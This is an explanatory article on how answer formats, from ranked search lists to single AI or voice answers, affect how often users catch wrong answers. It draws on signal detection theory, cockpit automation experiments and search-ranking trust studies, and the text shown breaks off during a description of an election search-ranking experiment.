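# Single answers, ranked options and how well users catch errors

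## What are the formats, and what counts as catching an error?

A search engine or an AI system can respond to a question in several formats. It can list web pages for the user to compare, put one answer above that list, give one answer alone, or offer a few answers to choose from. The format affects how fast people find what they want. It may also affect how often they notice that the system is wrong. This is harder to observe, because someone who accepts a wrong answer usually gets no sign that it was wrong.

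For years web search offered nearly nothing but a ranked list. By 2012 search engines had added direct answers for popular topics such as the weather, and Bernstein, Teevan and colleagues, in *Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail*, set out to extend them to thousands of rarer questions, such as a dog's normal body temperature. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa read one answer aloud, and conversational models such as ChatGPT write one. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify* that most search engines now include AI-written summaries, and that chatbots search the web before they reply. One product can therefore contain several formats, and catching errors depends on what users can see when they decide whether to believe an answer.

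### One question in six formats

Suppose a traveller asks, "Does melatonin help prevent jet lag?" Melatonin is a hormone that people take as a sleep aid.

A *ranked list* shows search results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract. The traveller might find a hospital's advice page, a review of clinical trials, a shop that sells melatonin and a page about insomnia that doesn't mention travel. The search engine orders the results by its estimate of their relevance, and doesn't give the probability that a page is right.

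Real lists are about as mixed as this one. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) tested search engines on yes-or-no health questions like the melatonin one and found that only 60 to 70% of the ranked results gave the correct answer. Most of the rest gave no clear answer. When those pages were excluded, the figure rose to 80 to 90%, though 10 to 15% of responses were still incorrect. The top result did well enough that the paper concludes it is sufficient.

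If two pages in a list give opposite answers, at least one is wrong, so the traveller has a reason to look further even without knowing anything about melatonin. Agreement between pages is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten pages may all have copied the same mistaken source.

A *featured snippet* is a passage that the search engine takes from one web page and shows in a box above the ranked list. For the traveller, it might be two sentences from the hospital's page, beginning "Yes, melatonin can help", with the page's title and address beneath. The other answers are still in the list, but the user has to read down it to learn that one of them conflicts with the snippet.

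An *AI summary*, such as Google's AI Overviews, appears in the same place, but a model writes it from several pages. It might read, "Melatonin helps many travellers, especially on long eastward flights," a sentence that perhaps no single page contains. Links show which pages the model used, but a user reading the summary learns of a disagreement among those pages only if the model mentions it.

A *chat reply* comes without the list and may or may not include links. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a "source barrier" around models that do not retrieve documents, meaning that the user cannot easily check the answer and has to trust it. Citations lower that barrier but do not remove it, because the model still gathers and condenses the material and may misrepresent a cited page. The traveller can get rival answers, but only by thinking to ask whether any studies disagree.

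A *spoken reply* gives the user the least to inspect. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing research on voice assistants, says they aim to give a single best response. The traveller hears "Yes, melatonin can help with jet lag", perhaps with the name of a website, and has nothing to scroll back through.

A *set of options* shows several candidate answers together, for example "yes, for most travellers", "yes, but only across many time zones" and "no clear benefit". The answers might come from different models or from repeated attempts by one model. A prediction set is a statistical version, a list built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. The user has to choose among the options, and they may all be wrong.

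| Format | Rival answers | Source names | Disagreement | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | One per result, some off topic | Title and address for each result | Visible where extracts conflict | The engine's ranking |
| Featured snippet | In the list below the box | One page | Visible to a user who compares box and list | One passage first, then the ranking |
| AI summary | In the list below the text | Usually links to several pages | In the text only if the model includes it | The model's text first, then the ranking |
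| Chat reply | On request | In some replies | Only if the model includes it | The sequence of points in the text |
| Spoken reply | Usually none | Sometimes one website | Rarely audible | None |
| Set of options | Side by side | Depends on the design | Visible at once | Ranked or unranked |

### The dilemma of the direct answer

In November 2019 the computer scientist Martin Potthast gave a talk on this development at Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre for computer science. *Conversational Search* (Anand, Cavedon and colleagues, 2020) records his definition of a direct answer as a single answer that satisfies a potentially complex information need and leaves the user with nothing further to do. Such answers are fast and convenient, but the user accepts a risk of error and what Potthast called "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making". *The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen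 and Stein, 2020) argues that this trade-off has greater drawbacks than are first apparent, both for people who build search engines and for those who use them.

A single answer gives users fewer possibilities to consider, which is a drawback even when the answer is right. A traveller who hears only "yes" learns nothing about direction of travel, timing or dose, any of which a ranked list might have mentioned. Errors may also be harder to catch, because people find it difficult to doubt an answer when they haven't thought of an alternative. Potthast singled out voice-only systems for this problem because they usually don't indicate that other answers exist.

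He also thought that convenience was apparently winning, and there is evidence that users value it. Bernstein and colleagues tested short inline answers, each with a title and a link to the source page, on 361 participants. The answers improved people's ratings of search quality and their ability to meet a need without clicking through to a page. But users who don't open the page skip their easiest way to check for errors. They seem to be aware of the risk. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) studied 22 people who used web search and chat, and participants described a tradeoff between less effort and the possibility of misinformation and missing sources.

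*Search Engines Post-ChatGPT* (2024) restates the dilemma for AI-written results as an "efficiency-reliability trade-off", in which a search engine that synthesizes pages instead of listing them gives up depth, diversity and accuracy for speed. The criticism about accuracy concerned the systems of early 2024 and is now dated. The point about diversity depends less on model quality, since even a very accurate single answer leaves out other answers.

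None of this shows that people catch fewer errors in a direct answer. A single answer can be more accurate than the average page in a list and still make it hard for readers to notice when it is wrong. To test this, researchers have to measure how well users judge answers separately from how accurate the system is.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

A user who judges an answer can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

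| | User rejects or corrects the answer | User accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | Caught error | Overreliance |
| **Answer is right** | False alarm, or underreliance | Correct acceptance |

The *error detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the user rejects or corrects. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that the user rejects. *Overreliance* means accepting a system's wrong answer, and *underreliance* means rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses both terms in the same way. Under these definitions, a detection rate of 60% is the same finding as an overreliance rate of 40%.

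Some researchers define overreliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which the user answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and decides again. Only a switch from a right first answer to wrong advice counts as overreliance. Suppose the traveller already has a mistaken belief about the dose of melatonin, and a chat reply contains the same mistake. Accepting the reply is overreliance in the broad sense but not in the strict one, because the advice didn't change the traveller's answer. The strict definition isolates the AI's influence, but it suits laboratory studies better than everyday searches, where people often ask because they have no first answer. Percentages from the two kinds of study are not comparable. Raees and Papangelis, who found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, describe the field's constructs as still fragmented.

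One cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of searching for evidence oneself. The term comes from research in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers errors of commission, as when an AI summary gives the wrong dose and the traveller takes it, and errors of omission, as when the summary leaves out a warning about another medicine and the traveller never looks for one. Detection rates capture errors of commission more easily, because an omission leaves no false statement on the screen to reject.

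*Verification* means checking an answer against something other than the answer itself. It differs from catching an error, because a person can check a wrong answer and still believe it. *Blending Queries and Conversations* found a correlation of only 0.03 between using at least one verification tactic and answering correctly, across 88 search sessions. The sample was small and could have hidden a modest benefit, but the result is a reason not to count clicks on sources as caught errors.

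Researchers also have to decide how to count replies that give no definite answer. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) found that search engines, language models and AI Overviews were about equally accurate when they gave a definite answer, but their ranking changed when unclear replies counted as errors. All three did better when the correct answer was yes than when it was no. If that pattern holds beyond Chinese-language queries, a traveller who asks "Does melatonin help?" is more likely to get a wrong answer if the correct answer is no.

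### Why average accuracy hides error detection

If a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, a user who accepts every answer finishes with 90 correct answers but has caught none of the 10 errors.

If a system gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and users catch and correct 6 of those errors with one format and 2 with another, final accuracy is 96% with the first format and 92% with the second, assuming neither causes false alarms. The detection rate is two thirds lower with the second format, but average accuracy is only four points lower, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. In general, the difference in average accuracy equals the system's error rate multiplied by the difference in detection rates, so as systems improve, average accuracy becomes a weaker measure of how well users catch errors.

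Many studies nevertheless report the average. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some do not measure overreliance and test only whether a person with an AI does better than the person alone. Measuring how often people agree with the AI is no better because, as Raees and Papangelis object, it does not show whether the advice they agreed with was correct. If a system is right nine times in ten, blind agreement looks like good judgement.

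Yazan and colleagues raise the same objection to comparisons of chatbots with web search, where similar average accuracy can hide a difference in reliance. In their own experiment, they fixed the error rate in advance so that every participant had three errors to catch. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer in view, and three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. This makes the experiment less realistic, because few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and participants who notice the errors may become warier than they are at home.

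### Separating skill from suspicion

Anyone can raise their detection rate to 100% by rejecting everything. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) observe that a test which scores only caught errors rewards suspicion. Their remedy is to mix in true but surprising statements and score false alarms as well.

The standard tool for combining the two rates is signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out for psychologists. Applied to wrong answers, it works as follows. Each answer leaves the user with some impression that it might be wrong. Wrong answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap: some errors look fine and some truths look odd. The user rejects an answer when the impression passes a certain threshold, the criterion. A lower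 criterion means more caught errors and more false alarms together. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the user has to be better at telling the two groups apart, and that ability is *sensitivity*. Its usual measure is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average impressions that the two groups leave, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A user who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whether that rate is 5% or 95%.

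Here are two users who each judge the same 100 answers, 10 of them wrong.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Right answers rejected, of 90 | 9 | 27 |
| Detection rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| z(detection rate) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.52 |
| d′ (from unrounded values) | about 1.53 | about 1.37 |

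MRC CBU's lookup table *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates* lists the same two values of d′. The second user catches more errors only because they are more willing to reject answers, and they also rejected 27 sound ones. If the first user were equally willing, with a false alarm rate of 30% and the same sensitivity as before, their detection rate would rise to about 84%.

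The gap in d′ between the two users is too small to show that the first is more skilled. One more catch, 7 of 10 instead of 6, would raise the first user's d′ from 1.53 to 1.81. Because a single checking task contains few errors, Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks. With few errors, rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also frequent, and z is infinite at those rates. A common correction adds one half to the number of rejections and one to the number of answers in each group before dividing. d′ is independent of suspicion only if both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, an assumption that cannot be tested with simple accept-or-reject data.

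In an industrial example from Stanislaw and Todorov, quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because their criterion changes, so remedies for declining sensitivity would not work. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same analysis for people who supervise AI. It can also be applied to answer formats. A general warning above every answer might make users reject more answers, both right and wrong, which could raise the detection rate without raising d′. A layout that exposes conflicting sources might help users tell wrong answers from right ones, which would raise d′ and could also raise the detection rate.

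Suspicion can still be worthwhile. The first user in the example makes 13 mistakes, 4 missed errors and 9 false alarms, and the second makes 29. Someone who accepts everything makes only 10, so blind trust does best if all mistakes are equally bad. But if a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the first and second users do equally well, and above that ratio the second does better. Peh and colleagues give a general rule for setting the best criterion, based on how common errors are and the value of each outcome. When 90% of answers are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a user should reject an answer only if the impression it leaves is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. For the traveller, a false alarm may mean an extra minute of reading and a missed error may mean the wrong dose, so the threshold should be much lower.

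## What did cockpit studies find about ready-made recommendations?

Accepting wrong advice can have far worse consequences for a pilot than rejecting good advice. Engineers studied how pilots handle computer recommendations long before AI systems answered search queries. In two experiments, they made the computer give bad advice to see who followed it.

### From every alternative to one

The usual scale for describing how much a computer does for a person has ten levels of automation. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. The best-known version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, is roughly as follows.

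| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program so determines |
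| 10 | Makes every decision and acts without the person |

Levels 2 to 4 correspond loosely to the answer formats. A ranked list is closest to level 2, although no search engine lists every possible answer. A set of options is level 3, and a single answer is level 4. Going from a few options to one is a single step out of nine, but the scale doesn't measure whether that step makes errors much harder to catch.

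Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also separated four stages at which a computer can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump that delivers it. The stages are partly independent, so a machine can make the diagnosis by itself and leave the treatment to the doctor.

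Answers can also differ in whether they describe a situation or recommend an action. A chat reply might tell the traveller from the melatonin example that several trials found a benefit on eastward flights, or it might recommend taking a tablet at bedtime for three nights. Both are single answers, so a system can change what kind of answer it gives without changing how many it gives. The cockpit experiments are relevant to both choices.

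### Thirty pilots and one bad route

Rerouting an airliner around a storm requires weighing fuel, time, turbulence and the chance that the forecast is wrong. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy built a planning program to study how a computer's suggestions affect the way pilots search for alternatives. They randomly assigned 30 pilots from eight major airlines to three versions of the program, ten to each. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience.

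In the *sketching* version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The *on-request* version added a tool that found the shortest route within the pilot's chosen limits on turbulence and rain. In the *automatic* version, the computer also displayed its own route, which avoided all forecast turbulence and rain, as soon as the case opened. Pilots in this group could still sketch routes or request others, and their instructions included a reminder that they could develop their own plan.

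Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. A session lasted three hours and training took about half of it, which left over 20 minutes per case on average.

In Case 3, the program recommended a poor route for a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered along the way, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. The program suggested going east, between two severe storm cells that might grow and merge, when a westerly route was better. It made this mistake because it treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a narrow gap between two predicted storms as a clear path.

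One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten on-request pilots and four of the ten automatic pilots. The automatic group therefore had a detection rate of 60%. The sketching group had no suggestion to reject, so its result shows how often pilots make the same mistake unaided. The on-request figure is harder to interpret because the suggested route depended on the request. Pilots who asked for a route free of all turbulence and rain got the bad eastern one, while those who allowed a little of each got the western one.

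Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. So at least three of the four pilots in the automatic group who accepted the bad route had explored an alternative to it, rather than simply taking what the computer gave them.

The think-aloud records suggest that several pilots in the automatic group looked at the computer's eastern route, then produced a western one and checked it for turbulence. They rejected the western route because the display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They saw no other plausible route, so they went back to the computer's. One of these pilots said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had selected.

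Layton and colleagues identify two processes. One is *elimination by aspects*, a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972, in which a person discards an option for failing a single criterion, without comparing the options on everything that matters. The other is acceptance by default. After the pilots ruled out the other route, the computer's suggestion was still on the screen, and they showed no sign of considering what would happen if the storms on either side of the suggested route moved.

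The criterion they used also favoured the computer's route. The program had chosen that route to avoid forecast turbulence, so a turbulence check was unlikely to count against it. The route was weak because the program had ignored the uncertainty of the forecast. Even a genuine check can miss an error if it tests only what the system has already considered.

Pilots could also make this kind of mistake without a suggestion. The one sketching pilot who took the route between the two storm cells built it one navigation point at a time, avoiding the nearest bad weather at each step. He never compared the whole eastern route with the western one, and he too said afterwards that west was clearly better.

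### Why drawing a route changed what pilots noticed

Case 1 shows more clearly how the program's design affected the pilots' thinking, although nobody made a serious mistake. A line of storms blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north around it. In each group that received computer suggestions, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's path. Only two of the sketching pilots drew that path, while six chose a more cautious one farther from the storms.

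The difference came from one point on the map, where a pilot could either turn south toward the destination or continue north of the storm for another leg. Pilots who were sketching had to zoom in to draw that leg. On the enlarged map, they saw that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm, and they began discussing what would happen if the storm moved. Of the 20 pilots with access to computer routes, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and thought it was fine. They could have zoomed in too, but their task didn't require it.

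This is why Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" and "overtrust" shallow labels. Overreliance describes the outcome for the pilots in the automatic condition who flew east in Case 3, but to know what to change, a designer needs an account of which map a pilot looked at and what decision the pilot was making at the time. The researchers admit that, although they had expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, they hadn't foreseen that this would happen in Case 1.

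| Pilots out of ten who | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the computer's path in Case 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Worked out several specific routes in Case 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Looked at the wind map in Case 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Worked out more than one kind of route in Case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chose the bad eastern route in Case 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Went north, as the computer suggested, in Case 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

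Case 4 had no clearly right answer. The northern route saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, while the southern one gave more protection against a storm drifting northeast. Slightly more of the pilots in the automatic group followed the computer's recommendation, but the difference was too small to mean much.

### When the suggestion was good

In Case 2 the suggestions helped. Storms lay across a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. A northern detour was faster because there were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south, but the southern part of the storm line looked smaller, which made a southern detour tempting. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine of the ten in the on-request group went north.

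Three of the sketching pilots hadn't opened the wind map, which the paper gives as part of the reason for their choice. But seven of the ten on-request pilots hadn't opened it either, so most of that group reached the better route without seeing the main evidence for it. They were right because the computer's recommendation was right, and scoring only the final choice would rate them the same as a pilot who had compared the winds.

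The unaided pilots also had trouble finding good routes. In Case 3, one of them flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple advice to keep people involved by making them do more of the work. Designers have to compare the mistakes people make on their own with those a suggestion would introduce.

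### What groups of ten can prove

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one of the designs caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route in Case 3. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of accepting the poor route runs from about 12% to 74% in the automatic group and from under 1% to about 45% in the sketching group.

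Other results from the experiment are stronger. The difference in final routes in Case 1 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and the difference in exploration in Case 3 about 2% of the time. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the designs changed what pilots looked at and which routes they considered, but much weaker evidence that automatic suggestions led more of them to choose badly.

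The experiment also contained only one bad suggestion, so its effect can't be separated from the peculiarities of that flight or from the order of the cases. Pilots in the automatic group received two good suggestions before the bad one. People tend to grow less vigilant with a system that is nearly always right, and two good routes may have been enough for that to begin.

### A display that describes and a display that commands

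Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots many more chances to make errors. Their experiment dealt with ice, which can build up on an aircraft's wings or tail and make it stall. Pilots have limited means of judging ice for themselves. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which describes the experiment as part of a larger project, also reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots. In that survey, 93% named visual checks as their main way of detecting ice, but a pilot can't always see the tail, especially at night.

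Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tail in eight and nowhere in four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a *status display* showing where the ice was, and nine had a *command display* showing what to do about it. The displays were right 70% of the time.

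Wrong information is dangerous here because wing ice and tail ice call for different responses. The standard recovery from a wing stall, lowering the nose and adding power, can make a tail stall worse. A status display that misreports tail ice as wing ice therefore leads a well-trained pilot toward the wrong recovery, and a command display with the same error shows that recovery as an instruction.

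Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If those percentages held across all approaches, an aid that was right 70% of the time would produce stalls in about 39% of them, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one. This calculation assumes that pilots would behave the same way with a more reliable aid. They might well follow it more readily and be misled more often by its remaining errors.

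When the information was wrong, pilots with either display performed worse than the unaided group. The harm was greater with commands, and greater still when the icing condition was unfamiliar. For stalls, however, the accuracy of the display mattered far more than whether it showed status or gave commands. The stall figures combine the two displays, but if each accounted for half the cases, pilots with the status display must have stalled in at least 78% of cases with wrong information, even if those with the command display stalled every time.

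Andre and Wickens, who also found an advantage for status displays, offered a plausible reason for the remaining difference. They argued that a command makes the user work backwards. With a status display, a pilot reads that there is ice on the tail, compares this with how the aircraft feels and picks a response. A pilot given a command must first work out what state of the aircraft would justify it, and only then can compare that with how the aircraft feels, which there may be no time to do in an emergency.

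The researchers concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues favour the status display when there is time to think or when a wrong action would be disastrous. But when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, they suggest that a command may be worth having even though it will sometimes be wrong.

### How general is the pattern?

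Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation, helped at a later stage, or both. The set includes an early comparison by Crocoll and Coury (1990), Sarter and Schroeder's study, and an experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2007) that measured how accurately people made decisions with an automated aid. It does not include the Layton experiment.

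For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's performance. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1, when the two orders are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are the same. More automation tended to go with better performance while the automation worked (average tau 0.51), but with worse performance after it broke down (−0.34). It also tended to go with poorer situation awareness, which is people's grasp of what is happening around them (−0.29). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. The harm seemed most likely when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is also the difference between status displays and command displays.

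This broadly agrees with the icing experiment, but the failures are of a different kind. In the meta-analysis, performance after failure means how well people did the work by hand once the automation had stopped. In the icing experiment, the aid kept working but gave wrong information. People know when their automation has stopped, but they usually have no signal that an answer is wrong. The meta-analysis used only a figure for normal performance from Sarter and Schroeder's study, so its averages for failure are not evidence about wrong recommendations.

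Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out another weakness: only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance was worse in one of the four, no different in two and better in the icing study. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how people did when they had to take over, and it found no relation to the amount of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pattern may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they see little support for it in complex professional work. In their own simulator study of licensed nuclear plant operators, more automation left task performance unchanged and improved situation awareness.

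A single scale of automation levels probably doesn't describe real equipment. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of cockpit automation and then dropped them, because pilots switch functions such as the autopilot and automatic throttle on and off in combinations that don't form a simple order. Search products are also hard to place on a single scale, since one page can contain an AI summary, a featured snippet and a ranked list.

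Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach and argues that designers can adapt the trade-off model to answer some of the objections. Others still treat the matter as settled. Johnson (2025), for example, cites the meta-analysis for "clear trade-offs" between routine performance and recovery from failure. The narrower claim, that wrong advice does more damage when it tells people what to do, rests on less evidence than one might expect from the number 18, but evidence from working pilots supports it.

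### From the cockpit to an everyday question

Someone looking something up is usually more like the route-planning pilots than the icing pilots, who had to recover an aircraft within moments. The route-planning pilots had time, could request other options and could examine the weather data themselves, much as a traveller reading an AI summary can open its source pages.

The most obvious difference is expertise, which probably made the pilots' results better than an ordinary user's would be. Two pilots who flew east realized afterwards that west was preferable, but a traveller given a wrong answer about melatonin may not know enough to reconsider it. On the other hand, a pilot in the air has to fly some route, so rejecting the western one left the eastern one as the default, whereas the traveller can put off the decision or ask a pharmacist.

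Acceptance by default could easily happen in a search. The traveller reads "yes" in a summary, then reads "no" on a page and dismisses the page because it is ten years old. The traveller may then go back to the summary without asking how old its sources are. If this is common, opening a source will often fail to expose an error, which would fit the near-zero correlation between checking and answering correctly in *Blending Queries and Conversations*.

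The distinction between describing and recommending applies less neatly to search engines. A traveller can compare a reply that describes trial findings with other pages, but must first find the reasons behind a bare instruction about dose and timing. However, most questions people type into a search engine ask for a fact. A wrong fact is an error of description, and the pilots dealing with icing also did badly when the description was wrong.

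Neither experiment compared a single recommendation with a list of ready-made alternatives. The sketching pilots had to construct their routes, which is more like writing an answer from scratch than choosing one from a page of results. If their better performance in Case 3 was more than luck, it may have come from drawing the routes and not from the absence of a favoured answer.

Layton and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a design closer to a set of options. The computer would find the best route of each kind, for example one north of the storm and one south, and the pilot would choose between them. They expected this to make pilots look at the data that distinguished the routes, but warned that pilots might fixate on the options shown and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that one of them was poor. In Case 3, such a display could have shown the western and eastern routes side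 by side from the start. But it would still have shown moderate turbulence on the western route, and a pilot who rejected routes for that reason alone might have flown east anyway.

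## How well do people catch errors in a ranked list?

Someone reading a page of search results can choose among ready-made alternatives, unlike the pilots in the flight-planning experiment. The traveller from the melatonin example can spot conflicts between results, give more weight to a hospital's website than to a shop's, and open either page to see its evidence.

A ranked list can help users catch an error only if they look past the first result. They then have to notice that two pages conflict, which the extracts may not show, and decide which page to believe.

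### Looking past the first result

An analysis of about 300 million clicks found that 32.5% went to the first result, 17.6% to the second and fewer than 10% to results beyond the first page. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson cite these figures in a 2015 paper that Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. These clicks could be sensible, since the first result is often the best one.

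*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports an eye-tracking experiment with college students, designed to separate the effect of a search result's position from that of its quality. Some students saw Google's results in their original order, while others saw the top two swapped or all ten reversed. The students strongly favoured higher links, even when the extracts there were less relevant. Those given a worse order examined the page more carefully, but this didn't make up for the worse order.

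In 2016 Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany and reported the results in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. The result Google ranked first drew about 80% of first clicks when it was at the top of the page and about 50% when it was at the bottom. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. This is more encouraging than the original result, though most of these students were taking library and information courses. They also rated each extract's relevance after finishing the task, so opening a page may have affected how they rated its extract.

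The German tasks included finding a zoo's homepage and the year a clinic opened. People looking for a homepage can easily see when they have landed on the wrong page, but a wrong page about melatonin looks much like a right one. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched longer and succeeded less often when the page they needed was low in the list, especially when they were looking for information rather than a particular site.

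*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's research group, offers an explanation for the habit. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is nearly always right. People learn to trust it, and they carry that trust over to questions where the top result is less reliable.

### When most of the list is wrong

In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) deliberately put pages with false information into the list. Sixty university students judged whether each of ten medical treatments helps, does not help or has inconclusive evidence. The researchers took the right answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment, and chose only treatments with a clear verdict.

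Each student judged two treatments with no search results and eight with a page of ten results. On each page, either eight results were correct and two wrong, or two were correct and eight wrong. The researchers also varied whether the first correct result was ranked first or third.

| What the students saw | Gave the right answer | Gave the opposite answer | Answered "inconclusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
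| No results | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| Eight wrong pages, first right page third | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| Eight wrong pages, first right page at the top | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| Eight right pages, first right page third | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| Eight right pages, first right page at the top | 70% | 6% | 24% |

Students who saw a mostly wrong list did worse than students with no list, even though one of the top three results was always right. Putting a right result at the top of a mostly wrong list didn't raise their accuracy. It may have helped when the list was mostly right, but the effect of rank on accuracy could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, the mix of right and wrong results mattered more than whether the first one was right.

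One of the ten treatments was melatonin for jet lag, and the correct answer was that it helps. Eight of 12 students answered correctly without searching. With a list that was mostly correct, 19 of 24 did, compared with 9 of 24 with a list that was mostly wrong.

The majority view was wrong in half of the lists. Across all the lists, students were right 44% of the time, compared with 43% when they had no list. Their sensitivity, measured by d′, was also nearly the same. If the majority view on a page counts as the system's answer and any other response counts as rejecting it, students with a list rejected 62% of the wrong majorities and 35% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 0.68. Answers given without a list would have differed from the wrong majorities 80% of the time and from the right ones 57% of the time, for a d′ of about 0.67. Reading the results made students much more willing to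 accept the majority view, but there is no sign that it helped them tell a good page of results from a bad one. With only 120 unaided answers, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

Following the list is still a good policy if most lists favor the correct answer. If nine in ten had done so, these students would have been right about 60% of the time. Whether real lists are that good depends on the question. Pogacar and colleagues cite an audit of a major search engine in which about 81% of the top ten results on medical treatments reported that the treatment helps. A list like that is mostly wrong if the treatment doesn't help. The 2024 test of health questions found a better mix, but an average across questions can hide individual questions for which nearly every page is wrong.

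Among students shown a mostly wrong list, those who knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% of the time for the others. Even the knowledgeable students did no better than people who had seen no results.

### The same pages in a different order

Epstein and Robertson gave everyone the same search results and changed only their order. In their largest US experiment, 2,100 people read short biographies of Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, the candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine that offered 30 results on five pages. One group had the results favouring Gillard near the top, a second had those favouring Abbott near the top, and a third had a neutral order.

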